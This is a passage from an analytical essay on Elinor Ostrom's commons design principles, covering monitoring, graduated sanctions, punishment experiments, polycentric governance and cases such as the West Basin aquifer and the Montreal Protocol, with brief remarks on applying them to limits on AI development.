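The direction of causation remains unclear. Agrawal and Chhatre, whose work the review cites, studied 95 community forests in India and found that the ones with guards were in worse condition. They concluded that villagers tend to hire guards when a forest is already in poor condition. Conversely, a thriving community could add courts and committees because it has the resources to do so.

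Cox and colleagues kept five principles and proposed to split the other three permanently. The first principle now separates the boundary of the group from the boundary of the resource. The second separates fit with local social and environmental conditions from the balance between what users put in and what they take out. The monitoring principle separates watching the users from watching the resource. Cox and colleagues had tested a different division of monitoring, so the support for this one comes from individual studies. In one comparison of four American oyster fisheries, for example, the two that assessed their stocks seemed more sustainable.

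### Later tests

Baggio, Barnett and Perez-Ibara (2016), in *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons*, later analysed 69 cases from irrigation, fishing and forestry to find which combinations of principles led to success. Rules that fit local conditions mattered in all three activities, and so did proportionality, which the 2010 evidence had also supported. Monitoring mattered more where the resource stays in one place, as a forest does. The eight principles are therefore not equally important everywhere, and counting how many a community follows is a poor way to predict its success.

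It is also unclear what should count as success. Gari, Newton and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of the Global Applicability of Ostrom’s Design Principles*, asked whether an institution's longevity is the same as its success, and noted that earlier reviews contained little about this question or about how young institutions perform. Both gaps matter to anyone planning a new institution, who will need to judge whether it is robust while it is still young.

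Laboratory experiments are better than field studies at isolating causes. *Beyond Markets and States*, a revised version of Ostrom's Nobel lecture, reports that isolated, anonymous players took too much from a shared resource. When they were allowed to talk, they took less and earned more in total, even though nobody could enforce their promises. This is good evidence that communication helps, but communication isn't one of the eight principles, and experiments can't test how village institutions hold up over centuries.

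### Survivors, power and recipes

Ostrom can be criticized for choosing her main cases because they had lasted, since they may have had advantages besides good rules. A stable population is a good candidate. Törbel kept its numbers down for centuries through late marriage, celibacy and emigration, and the Japanese mountain villages she studied hardly grew between 1721 and 1846. In Mawelle, one of her failed cases, the population grew by 70% in the first three decades of the twentieth century, even before fish prices rose sharply. Perhaps good rules survive where little changes. Her comparison with failures partly answers this criticism, and the 77 later cases, which include many failures, answer it better. But neither review had a random sample of communities, and people who gave up on a commons long ago may have left no records.

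Cox and colleagues summarize an argument by Singleton and Taylor that the successful groups could satisfy the principles because they were communities of people who were vulnerable to one another. If that is right, a group of strangers could copy all eight principles and get little from them. Cox and colleagues accept that the principles are incomplete and that trust, markets and group size also matter.

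Other critics think the principles overlook power. For example, a village may hold an assembly where everyone can speak but a few landowners decide. Cox and colleagues reply that these critics object only to sham participation. That is a fair reply, but their review defined success as managing the resource well over the long term, so a village that saved its forest by shutting out its poorest families could have counted as a success.

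Ostrom's own cases raise the same difficulty. In her table, Ostrom credits Alicante, another Spanish irrigation community, with collective choice. Yet a farmer there needed 1.8 hectares to vote in the general assembly, and 63% of the farms were smaller than one hectare. She also observed that none of her long-lived cases involved people who differed greatly in wealth, skills or knowledge. At Bodrum in Turkey, where small boats competed with trawlers and charter boats, the fishers never agreed on effective rules, and she thought their conflicting interests were part of the reason. The principles have therefore worked best among people who were already fairly equal.

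The last risk is that officials will treat the principles as a recipe. Ostrom warned against universal remedies and attributed the successes partly to the differences in their rules. Valencia let each farmer take what he needed in turn. Murcia, which was drier, gave each farmer a fixed amount of time at the water. Alicante had a dam, so its farmers knew roughly how much water was coming and could buy and sell hours of it. An official who imposed one set of rules on all three to satisfy the other seven principles would break the second, which requires rules to fit local conditions. Something like this happened in Nepal, where the municipality of Dhulikhel banned all harvesting in a forest, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected. According to Cox and colleagues, compliance was very low and the forest came under heavy pressure.

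They recommended instead diagnosing what kind of problem a group has before choosing an institution for it. They had not studied any much larger systems, so they could not say whether the principles hold there. They thought several plausibly would, including fair sharing of costs and ways to settle disputes. Oran Young, a scholar of environmental governance whom they cite, considered this unlikely.

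### Conditions common to the successful cases

Ostrom's long-lived cases had more in common than the eight principles. Any proposal to copy their institutions elsewhere should be compared with the circumstances in which they worked:

- The groups were fairly small. The largest in her book had about 15,000 users, and each resource lay within one country.
- Users depended on the resource for much of their living, and its ruin would have hurt most of them in similar ways.
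- They expected to remain neighbours and to pass their land on to their children, so they cared about the future and about their reputations.
- They did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or knowledge.
- Populations were stable, and people had generations in which to correct bad rules.
- Cheating was cheap to detect, often because the person it would hurt was standing nearby.
- A single breach usually did limited damage, so the group could survive some theft and keep its penalties mild.
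- Outside governments tolerated the users' rules or supported them.

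## How monitoring and graduated sanctions hold without a ruler

Irrigators in Castellón who stole water faced fines of only a few pennies, yet few thefts were recorded. Economists used to find such cases hard to explain, because someone has to catch and punish thieves, and that person gives up time and goodwill for a benefit that goes mostly to his neighbours.

Among Hardin's ten herders, a neighbour who makes another remove an extra cow saves the village 2 units of grazing but gains only 0.2 himself. If he would lose more than that in the quarrel, he does better to leave it to someone else. The other neighbours can all reason the same way, and the cow stays. A rule against extra cows therefore leaves the herders with another dilemma of the same kind, about who will enforce it.

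Theorists often avoided the problem of who would enforce the rules by assuming an outside ruler who sees everything and punishes at no cost. But in Ostrom's long-lived cases, no outside authority was present enough to enforce the rules from day to day. Game theorists offered a strategy called the grim trigger, in which everybody cooperates until somebody cheats, and then everybody cheats forever. The collapse of cooperation is the punishment, so nobody has to impose one. But everyone must know what everyone else has done, and a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. Ostrom had never come across a group that behaved this way. She also pointed out that if reputation and shared norms were enough, villagers would not have paid for guards.

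### Why users watch each other

Elinor Ostrom's explanation begins with the effort of monitoring, which well-chosen rules can reduce. When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the farmer waiting for his turn deters the current user from running over, and the current user deters him from starting early. Neither has to make a special trip to monitor the other. The same is true of the fishers at Alanya, Turkey, who take turns at the fishing spots.

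Where users do need guards, they can give them reasons to do the job well. Guards in the Spanish irrigation systems kept part of each fine, and detectives in Japanese mountain villages kept the sake they collected from offenders. The users could easily dismiss a lazy guard. They also kept watching the guards and each other, so a theft that one person missed did not have to lead to many more. An ordinary villager who caught a cheat also gained some standing as a protector of the commons.

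Watching also gives the watcher useful information. Many people are conditional cooperators, who keep to a rule as long as they believe most others do. Ostrom drew on the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had used this idea to explain why people pay their taxes. Levi's taxpayers are willing to pay if the government keeps its side of the bargain and other people pay too, but nobody wants to be the "sucker" who pays while others evade. A farmer in this position needs to know how much cheating goes on. Ostrom argued that if he spends an evening at the canal and catches nobody, he has learned something valuable, because he now knows he can safely go on obeying the rule himself. Earlier theorists had treated such an evening as wasted.

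Levi thought coercion was essential to this kind of cooperation, because people trust each other more when they know someone will punish cheats. In her theory a ruler normally did this, but Ostrom showed users doing it themselves.

This explains monitoring better than it explains punishment. Once the farmer has seen his neighbour steal, he has the information he wanted and could leave the confrontation to somebody else. In the villages, guards who received a share of the fine often confronted offenders instead. Anger also seems to be part of why people punish, as experimenters later found.

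### What a small fine does

In Ostrom's account, catching a water thief is useful even if the fine is only a few pennies, which looks too small to deter anyone. This stops the theft and may recover the water. The thief loses some of his reputation, because the guard will tell everyone. He also learns that the guards are alert, which gives him less reason to suspect that his neighbours are stealing from him. If he is a conditional cooperator, that is a reason to go back to obeying the rule.

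The person who imposes the fine can ask what happened, and may find that a normally honest man was desperate. He has a reason to keep the fine small, since he might be in the same trouble one day and want some understanding himself. If someone keeps offending, other users may start to copy him, so the group raises the penalty, up to banishment.

Conditional cooperators don't need everyone else to comply perfectly. During the 1930s depression, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka broke the rules of the common forest, creeping out at night to fell trees larger than the permitted size. According to the political scientist Margaret McKean, whose account Ostrom quotes, the inspectors saw this and kept quiet because they sympathized and were confident that the trouble was temporary and could not really harm the commons. The villagers tried to take no more than they needed. The forest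 survived, though the inspectors' tolerance would have looked less wise if the depression had lasted another ten years.

### A condition for compliance

The reasoning so far can be put as a simple inequality. A self-interested user complies when

g ≤ p × (s + v)

where g is the gain from cheating, p is the chance of detection, s is the penalty, and v is the value of future membership, which the cheat stands to lose.

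Suppose an irrigator could gain 10 by taking water out of turn. He has a 0.5 chance of being caught, in which case he would be fined 5 and lose his place on the canal, which is worth 30 to him. His expected loss from cheating is 0.5 × (5 + 30), or 17.5, which is more than 10, so he waits his turn. The fine contributes only 2.5 of the 17.5, and the rest comes from the possible loss of his place. The table shows what happens when his circumstances change.

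| Situation | Gain | Chance of detection | Penalty | Future value | Expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 30 | 17.5 | Complies |
| He is about to sell up and leave | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | Cheats |
| He is leaving, but the fine is four times as high | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 | 10 | Just complies |
| Neighbours stop watching closely | 10 | 0.25 | 5 | 30 | 8.75 | Cheats |
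| A drought threatens his whole crop | 25 | 0.5 | 5 | 30 | 17.5 | Cheats |

A small fine deters members from breaking the rules only if they value staying in the group. A large fine is needed to deter people who expect to leave or who never needed the group, and an AI developer might well be in that position.

The inequality overstates how well small fines deter theft, because it assumes that a farmer loses the whole value of his membership as soon as somebody notices the theft. Under graduated sanctions, a first offender pays the fine and stays, losing only some reputation besides. If that reputation is worth a tenth of his future membership, or 3, the expected loss from a single theft is 0.5 × (5 + 3), or only 4. A purely selfish irrigator would steal once. The low theft rate at Castellón suggests that most farmers did not calculate this way, or that they valued their reputation very highly.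 So graduated sanctions seem to rely on people who are willing to comply even when stealing would benefit them, provided that others comply too.

### Promises and fines in the laboratory

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are only words. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested this by giving groups of students the chance to make agreements, the power to punish one another, or both. In each round, the eight members of a group divided tokens between a safe investment that paid 5 cents a token and a common pool. The pool paid well at first, but its return fell as the group put more in. Selfish players would be expected to invest 8 tokens each in the pool, or 64 in total, but the group would have earned the most by investing 36.

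Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarizes the results. These are the figures for groups in which each member had 25 tokens a round, enough to do the pool serious damage:

| What the group could do | Share of maximum earnings | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | −3% | – |
| Fine each other, without talking | 39%, but fees and fines cancelled the improvement | – |
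| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | – |
| Agree on their own limits and fines | 93% | 4% |
| Same opportunity, but no agreement reached | 56% | 42% |

Students paid between 5 and 20 cents to fine another player, who lost between 10 and 80 cents. A selfish player would never have paid, because the benefit went to the whole group. The students paid often, and more often when fining was cheap. Most fines hit players who had taken too much, but some fined players retaliated against those they suspected of fining them.

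When members had only 10 tokens each, talking before every round was enough for groups to earn nearly the maximum, and members broke their promises on just 19 of 368 occasions. They could see the group's total but not who had cheated, so they scolded the unknown offender. Ostrom quotes one complaint that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and says such remarks often brought the cheat back into line.

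The 93% is the most striking number in the table, but it needs the most care to interpret because it comes from the four groups out of six that chose to make an agreement. Those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, and the same may be true of villages that write their own rules.

Later experiments also found that communication worked better than punishment. *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* found that informal agreements worked well in a common-pool game, but that punishment did not raise cooperation, with or without such agreements. A team from Arizona State and Indiana universities, including Ostrom, had players steer figures around a screen to collect shared tokens. Communication worked better than penalties, according to the news release, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010).

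### Strangers who pay to punish

Other experimenters have found punishment far more effective. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four. In each round, every member received 20 tokens and could keep them or put them into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so it cost the giver 0.6 and brought the group 1.6. If all four gave everything, each ended with 32 tokens. If one gave nothing and the other three gave everything, the free rider ended with 44 and the others with 24 each.

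The students played ten rounds in which they could only contribute, and ten in which they could also punish. Each punishment point destroyed a tenth of the target's earnings in that round. The first point cost the punisher 1 token, and the price then rose, so ten points against one person cost 30 tokens in total. One point from each of the three contributors would have cut the free rider's 44 tokens to about 31, slightly less than he would have earned by contributing. But each contributor would have preferred to let the other two pay for the punishment.

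Players could not talk and never learned who the others were. Some stayed in the same group throughout, while others changed groups every round and so could expect no future benefit from punishing someone.

| | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 of 20 | 17.0 of 20 |
| New group each round | 3.7 of 20 | 11.5 of 20 |

In fixed groups, 82.5% of players contributed everything they had in the last round with punishment, while 53% of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. In one group, all four members went from giving nothing to giving the full 20. Contributions jumped in the first round in which punishment was possible, which suggests that players took the threat seriously.

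Fehr and Gächter explain the difference by the mix of people in a group. Some are selfish, some are conditional cooperators, and some are willing to pay to punish. Without fines, people can punish a free rider only by ceasing to contribute, which hurts everybody. The conditional cooperators then see contributions falling and give up too. Fines let people punish the free rider alone. The punishers also matched the penalty to the offence without being told to. In the fixed groups, someone who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, a loss of about two thirds of that round's earnings, while smaller shortfalls drew fewer points. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishing to anger at free riders. That would explain why people punish when they can't gain from it, and it may be part of why a farmer doesn't let a theft go.

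Fines alone worked very well in Zurich but very badly in Ostrom's laboratory, probably in large part because the games differed. In Fehr and Gächter's game, an extra token does the same good however many the group has already given, so everyone can see that members should give everything. In Ostrom's common-pool game, members first have to work out how much is too much to take, and they need to talk to do that. Fisheries and canals are more like the common-pool game.

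### Punishing the cooperators

Most early experiments on punishment took place in the United States and western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same contribution game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston to Chengdu. Groups stayed together for ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each token a punisher spent removed three from the target.

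Punishment increased cooperation in 11 of the 16 cities and did not change it significantly in the other five. In Melbourne, it raised the average contribution from 4.9 tokens to 14.1. Students in Athens gave 6.4 tokens without punishment and 5.7 with it. Boston had the highest contributions under punishment, at 18 of 20 tokens.

Students in every city punished free riders, with only slight differences in severity. The cities differed much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, punishing someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. In some cities, students punished generous members as harshly as free riders. Contributions were lower where antisocial punishment was more common (rank correlation −0.90). Revenge was a likely motive. Players who had lost tokens in one round tended to punish cooperators more in the next, presumably because they guessed that cooperators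 were responsible.

Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were readier to excuse tax evasion or fare dodging. A sample of sixteen groups of undergraduates can't establish why. But Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment probably works best alongside good courts and police, not as a replacement for them, and that the damage done by revenge is one reason for modern states to take over punishment. This casts doubt on the hope that peers can enforce a limit wherever the state is missing or distrusted, since those may be the places where peers punish people who cooperate.

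The villages arguably had protection against this. Students in these experiments could fine anyone, for any reason, in secret, whereas a farmer in Valencia who wanted to hurt his neighbour had to accuse him in front of the syndics outside the cathedral, where the neighbour could answer. The experiments tested punishment without Ostrom's sixth principle, a quick and low-cost place to settle disputes, and the results suggest that this principle matters more than its place on the list implies.

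### Whether penalties should rise

*Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment that compared graduated penalties, which rose with a player's record of past offences, with strict penalties, which did not depend on that record. Graduated penalties sustained cooperation better in the long run. The results only partly supported the idea that sanctions work better when the group has chosen them itself.

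*Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) examined the historical rules of commons in several parts of Europe and concluded that graduated sanctions mattered less than Ostrom had suggested. It found that commoners used them mainly for immediate threats to the resource. Written rules may miss the mildest responses, though, because a neighbour's warning or a guard's decision to look away would leave no trace in an archive.

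In a related study of Dutch commons, Forsman, De Moor and colleagues (2021) found more rules about sanctions in the first half of a common's life than in the second. They think sanctions may have helped establish the commons but were not the key to their survival. This fits the idea that punishment first builds confidence and habit later does much to keep people following the rules. The finding is less encouraging for a new institution, which would need its penalties most at the start, before its members have much reason to value belonging to it.

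### What small stakes can show

Laboratory experiments are good for ruling out general claims about behaviour. Fehr and Gächter's results, for example, ruled out the claim that people pay to punish a stranger only when they expect to profit from it. Because the experimenters changed one rule at a time, they could also attribute the change in behaviour to that rule, which nobody can do for Törbel.

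The stakes were low, however. Fehr and Gächter's students earned about $34 for two hours, including $12.50 for turning up. Few people would risk much for that sum or lose much by being honest. In the contribution games, the computer also reported what every member had given, so detection was certain. Members had equal endowments and power to punish, and nobody could leave or take revenge after the session.

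The students in the experiment decided whom to fine and paid to do so, but the computer deducted the fines, so they never had to collect from someone who refused. This is a serious gap in the evidence on whether rules can hold without a ruler, because the experimenter was in effect acting as one.

Experiments with people who live from a shared resource offer some evidence that behavior in cooperation games carries over to real life. The economists Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt ran a contribution game with fishers on a Brazilian lake. The fishers who gave more in the game also used nets with a wider mesh, which lets young fish escape.

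In Colombia, the economist Juan-Camilo Cardenas and two colleagues asked villagers in ten places how long they would spend harvesting a forest. In five places, the villagers could discuss the decision. In the other five, they had to obey an imposed limit, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round and a fine that the experimenters kept secret from the neighbours. The villagers under the imposed limit harvested more than those who had only talked. This may be because a secret fine put no one's reputation at risk, and because inspections were so rare that the fine would have to be sixteen times the gain to deter a selfish person.

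### Mistakes, hardship and determined cheats

Graduated penalties work best when most offences come from error or bad luck. Suppose a farmer takes 25 turns at the water each year and has a 1% chance on each turn of misreading the rota or being wrongly accused by a guard. If the canal's members expelled people for a first offence, an honest farmer would have about a 22% chance of losing his place within a year. If they expelled people only for a third offence in the same year, the chance would be about 0.2%. Under the stricter rule, the group would soon lose many honest members, along with their labour and their help in monitoring the water.

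Hardship is similar. In the drought row of the table above, the farmer steals because his crop is at stake, and raising the fine from 5 to 10 would not have stopped him. Expelling him would remove someone who will comply again when it rains.

The same leniency helps a person who plans his offences. Suppose the fine for stealing water from a canal is 5 for a first offence and 10 for a second, and a third leads to expulsion. A farmer who gains 10 from each theft, escapes detection half the time and doesn't care what his neighbours think can expect to steal four times before the guards have caught him twice. He gains 40 and pays 15 in fines. Then he stops, because another theft would risk expulsion, an expected loss of 15 for a gain of 10. He treats the early fines as a low price for stealing. If he plans to leave the valley anyway, even the threat of expulsion won't stop him.

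Under graduated sanctions, penalties rise as the guards learn what sort of person they are dealing with. An irrigation community loses some water to theft in the meantime, but a canal can survive several thefts. This approach makes sense only while each offence does limited harm, which is the assumption most in doubt for dangerous AI. When a severe drought struck the Japanese village of Shiwa, a single broken dike could have ruined other people's crops, and even the guards were tempted. To prevent offences, all the adult men patrolled the dikes together every night until the emergency ended, each watching the others.

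## Polycentric governance and the role the state keeps in it

The men of Shiwa could guard their dikes together because they lived in one village. An aquifer, a river or the atmosphere serves many communities, and none can protect it alone. Elinor Ostrom proposed her eighth principle, nested layers of organization, for such resources. It drew on the broader idea of polycentric governance, which her husband Vincent had helped to develop. In polycentric governance, several decision-making centres are formally independent but take account of one another.

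### Many governments in one city

The idea grew out of a dispute over American cities. Reformers complained that metropolitan areas such as Los Angeles had too many overlapping cities, counties and special districts, and wanted a single large government instead. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) called this ideal "Gargantua" and argued that nobody could assume it would work better. A giant city might be the right size to run a harbour, but its residents could wait two or three years for a new sidewalk.

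Their article, reprinted in Vincent Ostrom's *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991), describes a polycentric political system as having many formally independent centres of decision. These centres form a system only if they take each other into account when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, or have somewhere to take their conflicts. The original text referred to "central mechanisms" for resolving conflicts, according to Tufts University's *Polycentrism*, while the reprint has "mediating mechanisms". The original wording, at least, allowed for a central means of resolving conflicts.

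Lakewood, a city near Los Angeles that incorporated in 1954, shows how this can work. It bought its public services from the county, which sold policing in units of one patrol car on continuous duty. Other new cities did the same, and each could instead provide a service itself or hire a neighbouring city or a private firm. A small city could therefore decide how much policing it wanted while a large department supplied it.

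Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues later compared police departments in several metropolitan areas and surveyed residents of 109 cities. *Polycentricity* (Aligica and Tarko, 2012) reports that areas with a mixture of small, medium and large departments generally did better than those with only one or two large ones. This is good evidence against putting local policing under a single metropolitan government. It is less relevant to a danger that crosses every boundary, because one city's failure can then harm all the others.

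### Why common rules belong to the definition

Vincent Ostrom came to think that the 1961 article had left out something essential. His *Polycentricity* (1972) took the missing element from Michael Polanyi, who had used the term "polycentricity" in 1951 to explain how science and markets organize themselves. In Polanyi's account, independent centres adjust to one another within a general system of rules. Traders, for example, make their own decisions, but they would have little reason to trade without laws that settle who owns what and someone to enforce contracts.

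Ostrom wrote that laws never enforce themselves, and that any lasting social order depends on somebody's ability to use sanctions. A monocentric system gives one office the final monopoly of legitimate force, while a polycentric system gives many officials limited powers to make, enforce and change the rules, and each can block some of what the others do. A polycentric system can therefore contain a great deal of coercion, as long as no single body controls all of it.

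Formal independence is not enough to keep a system polycentric. If a party boss decides who fills every office, the offices may look independent while the people in them follow the boss's orders. Vincent Ostrom thought American party machines had achieved this in some cities and states but never in the whole country, because too many offices were outside any one boss's control. The Soviet Union called itself a union of republics, but the Communist Party leadership ran it. A network whose tokens one buyer can acquire is vulnerable to much the same kind of control.

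Aligica and Tarko define polycentricity by three features: many centres of decision, a single system of rules that institutions or customs enforce, and an order that emerges as the centres compete with different ideas and methods. The centres must be able to act on their ideas as well as voice them, and they must find the rules useful. If the rules stop being useful to them, the system may collapse into violence. If one centre prevents the others from acting on their ideas, the system may become authoritarian.

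According to Tarko (2015) in *Polycentric Governance*, the common rules exist to limit free riding and the harm that centres do to others. A limit on dangerous AI computing would have to be one of these rules. Developers could still experiment with different models and safeguards, but a developer that ignored the limit would defeat its purpose.

Aligica and Tarko also note that outsiders often enforce the rules. For example, a judge in a commercial dispute belongs to the legal system, which the market depends on but is not part of. An observer could easily miss a similar dependence in a village with a successful fishery.

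### Four things it is not

Anarchy also has many centres of decision, but it may lack common rules. Rival militias fighting over a city act independently, but they do not form a polycentric system. Anarchy is harder to distinguish from polycentricity where people keep common rules without a state. Vincent Ostrom pointed out that merchants, professional societies and even organized criminals have set up their own arbitration. Aligica and Tarko count peaceful anarchy as polycentric because its rules work even though nobody has a monopoly of force. They report that some stateless societies have been peaceful and others violent.

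Federalism is one form of polycentricity. It divides power between levels of government and guarantees each level some independence, as the American constitution does for the national government and the states. Science is another form, but it has no such levels, and researchers in different countries can work on the same problem without dividing it by territory.

A system is merely fragmented when it has many centres that fail to deal with their common problems. Pasadena suffered from severe smog, but the city was too small to control the sources. Any city that cracked down alone would put its own firms at a disadvantage, so each could excuse its inaction by pointing to the others. The area had to create county pollution districts, and when these also proved too small, the state of California took on a larger role.

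Decentralization, in the usual administrative sense, means that a central body delegates some of its work and can take it back. A big city that opens neighbourhood offices can close them again, whereas Los Angeles County could not close Lakewood, because Lakewood was a separately incorporated city. Decentralists who want lasting limits on central power therefore need more than this kind of decentralization.

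### The water under Los Angeles

*Contracting and the Commons* quotes Elinor Ostrom's Nobel citation, which praised her for showing that local commons could succeed "without any regulation by central authorities or privatization". The groundwater basins of southern California, which she studied for her doctorate, are a good test of that claim.

The West Basin, on the Pacific coast of Los Angeles County, helped supply water to about 250,000 people and local industry around 1950. Users were pumping out water faster than it was naturally replaced, and seawater was seeping in. Each user had the same reason to keep pumping as Hardin's herders had to keep adding animals to their pasture.

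The dispute went to court, and a court-appointed referee who studied the basin called for a two-thirds reduction in pumping. None of the parties found this acceptable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, they instead negotiated an interim agreement to cut pumping by 25–30%, and nobody had to cut until at least 80% of the producers had signed. This protected early signers from being the only ones to cut back. If all producers had pumped equally, a 30% cut by 80% of them would have reduced the total by 24%, even if the rest had changed nothing.

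Two large producers refused to sign, one of them the city of Hawthorne. Years later, a court forced both to obey the agreement.

The pumpers designed most of the solution, but *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma* (Blomquist and Ostrom, 1985) emphasizes that public institutions and officials were involved throughout. The paper contrasts the basin with a theoretical fishery, modelled by the economists Lewis and Cowens, whose users restrain themselves without any institutions. In that model, the fishers are identical and know all about the fish and each other's catch. Communication and monitoring cost nothing, and cheating is deterred by a grim trigger, the threat that a single violation will end cooperation permanently.

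Real pumpers meet none of these conditions fully. Blomquist and Ostrom asked which institutions could help make up for what was missing. An association, for example, can bring pumpers together to talk, and a court or public agency can find out how much water there is. Pumpers who differ in size also need a way to share the costs, whereas identical fishers can divide everything equally.

In the West Basin, the courts supplied a neutral study, a setting for negotiation and a judgment that bound the holdouts. State law allowed residents to create public water districts, including one that could tax pumping to pay for refilling the aquifer. The court also appointed a state agency as watermaster to record how much each party pumped. In *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom stressed that the watermaster reported these figures to all the parties every year, so each pumper knew what the others were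 taking and that they could see his figure too.

A summary by Erik Nordman gives the courts a smaller role. He writes that the water managers built up trust and made their own rules rather than waiting for the courts or the state to impose limits. He credits them with a 30% cut and reports that in 2019, after years of drought, pumping in the region was still within the safe level established in 1952. But the managers had also secured water from the Colorado River, which made it easier to pump less.

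Ostrom gave weight to both the court and the participants. She wrote that the first steps came "in the shadow of a court order", but that the participants then used public arenas to impose limits on themselves (quoted in Inkstain's *Losing the groundwater pumping race to the bottom*, 2014).

Agreement was harder to reach between basins. In January 1955 an association of pumpers in the Central Basin, next to the West Basin, invited the main users upstream to talk. The upstream users formed their own association, but four of its cities soon left because they did not want to contract with the regional water supplier. Porse describes frustration growing downstream over the next few years.

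### Whether a backstop is a controller

The West Basin fits the argument in *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons* (Mansbridge 2014) that successful commons often depend on a higher level of government for four things. The state can threaten to impose its own solution if the users fail to agree. It can provide fairly neutral information and a place to negotiate agreements that are easy to reach and possible to enforce. It can also help to monitor the users and punish those who break the agreement. All four functions appear in *Governing the Commons*. In the West Basin, the referee's report supplied neutral information and, by proposing a two-thirds cut, gave the pumpers a reason to agree to a smaller one.

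A decentralist can reply that the state can act as a backstop without controlling the system. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors observed in 1961 that southern California's water suppliers always took their conflicts over shared basins to the state courts, and interpreted this as an effort by the suppliers to avoid control by a superior. The parties to a lawsuit usually define the issues, and the judge has limited control over the parties after the case ends. A legislature or a powerful agency might have exerted much more control over the suppliers.

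The history of Los Angeles shows what the suppliers had to fear. The city built the region's first great aqueduct by itself, then made neighbouring communities join it and give up their political independence in exchange for water. This caused so much opposition that later projects required consent. A coalition of cities organized the next aqueduct, from the Colorado River, through a new joint water district.

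The reply seems largely right about who governed the West Basin. Neither the court nor the watermaster was a central authority, because the court did not design the cuts and the watermaster could not rewrite them.

But Hawthorne never agreed to the limit and had to obey it anyway. The other pumpers kept their agreement going for years without Hawthorne, so it did not depend on full participation, but they also knew that a court could still deal with holdouts. The Nobel citation better describes how the pumpers chose their limits than how those limits came to bind everyone.

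### Five large systems

The Los Angeles basins all lay within one state. In *Governing large-scale social-ecological systems*, Fleischman, Ban and colleagues (2014) tested whether the design principles also work on a larger scale by comparing five cases: Indonesia's forests, pollution in the Rhine, Australia's Great Barrier Reef, the ozone layer and Atlantic bluefin tuna. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, governs the ozone case, and an international commission of fishing nations governs the tuna. In the table, "no effect" means that the researchers saw no clear effect on the outcome.

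| Principle | Indonesian forests | Rhine | Barrier Reef | Ozone layer | Atlantic tuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear who the users are | Contested | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1. Clear where the resource ends | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| 2. Rules fit conditions | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | No | Yes | Inconclusive | Yes | Yes, no effect |
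| 3. Users help change the rules | Little, more after 1998 | No, no effect | No, no effect | Yes | No |
| 4. Monitoring of resource and users | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| 4. Monitors answer to users | Little, more after 1998 | Interest groups stood in | No, no effect | International agencies stood in | Limited |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Weak or absent | For factories, not farms | Yes | Available, never used | Weak or absent |
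| 6. Ways to settle disputes | Democratic reforms stood in | Negotiations stood in | Yes | Negotiations stood in | No |
| 7. Users' right to organize | Weak, improving | Yes | No, no effect | No, but industry helped shape the rules | No, but users lobbied |
| 8. Nested layers | Little, more after 1998 | Yes | Minimal, no effect | Yes, no effect | Yes, no effect |
| **Outcome** | Decline | Partial improvement | Partial improvement | Partial improvement | Decline |

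Clear boundaries and monitoring of the resource had the most consistent support. The biggest difference from the village studies was that government or international agencies did most of the monitoring in the five large systems. Three of those systems improved, although Cox and colleagues had found that having monitors who answer to the users was among the features that best separated success from failure. Fleischman and colleagues suggest that environmental groups, scientists and elections may partly replace the accountability to users found in villages.

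The evidence on nesting is as weak in these cases as it was in the villages. The tuna commission had national rules within an international treaty and still failed, while the Barrier Reef improved under fairly centralized management. Fleischman and colleagues also contradict themselves about tuna. They list nesting as present in their table but count it as missing when they compare the two worst cases.

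The researchers conclude that graduated sanctions had strong support in four cases, but they also report finding no case in which such sanctions clearly affected the outcome. None of the three international regimes punished member countries, yet two of them improved. The researchers studied only five cases, which they chose partly because they knew them well, so their findings can suggest hypotheses but hardly test them.

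### How ozone, the Rhine and tuna differed

The success of the Montreal Protocol may not show that binding limits can work without punishment. The treaty allows trade sanctions, and although its members had never used them by 2014 and compliance was high, the threat may still have deterred violations. It also helped that industry found substitutes for the banned chemicals, that the large producer DuPont took part in the early negotiations, and that rich and poor countries agreed on how to share the costs.

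Each government could also still use coercion against companies in its own country that made banned chemicals. In 2018 and 2019, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen again and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal production, which foreign scientists could detect but had no power to stop.

Under the Rhine's pollution regime, large firms reported their own discharges and faced sanctions, and pollution from factories fell. Nobody monitored or punished farmers in the same way, and farm pollution proved much harder to reduce. Part of the difference is probably physical, since a factory's pipe is easier to inspect than the water running off thousands of fields. Even so, the regime worked best where someone could identify polluters and sanction them.

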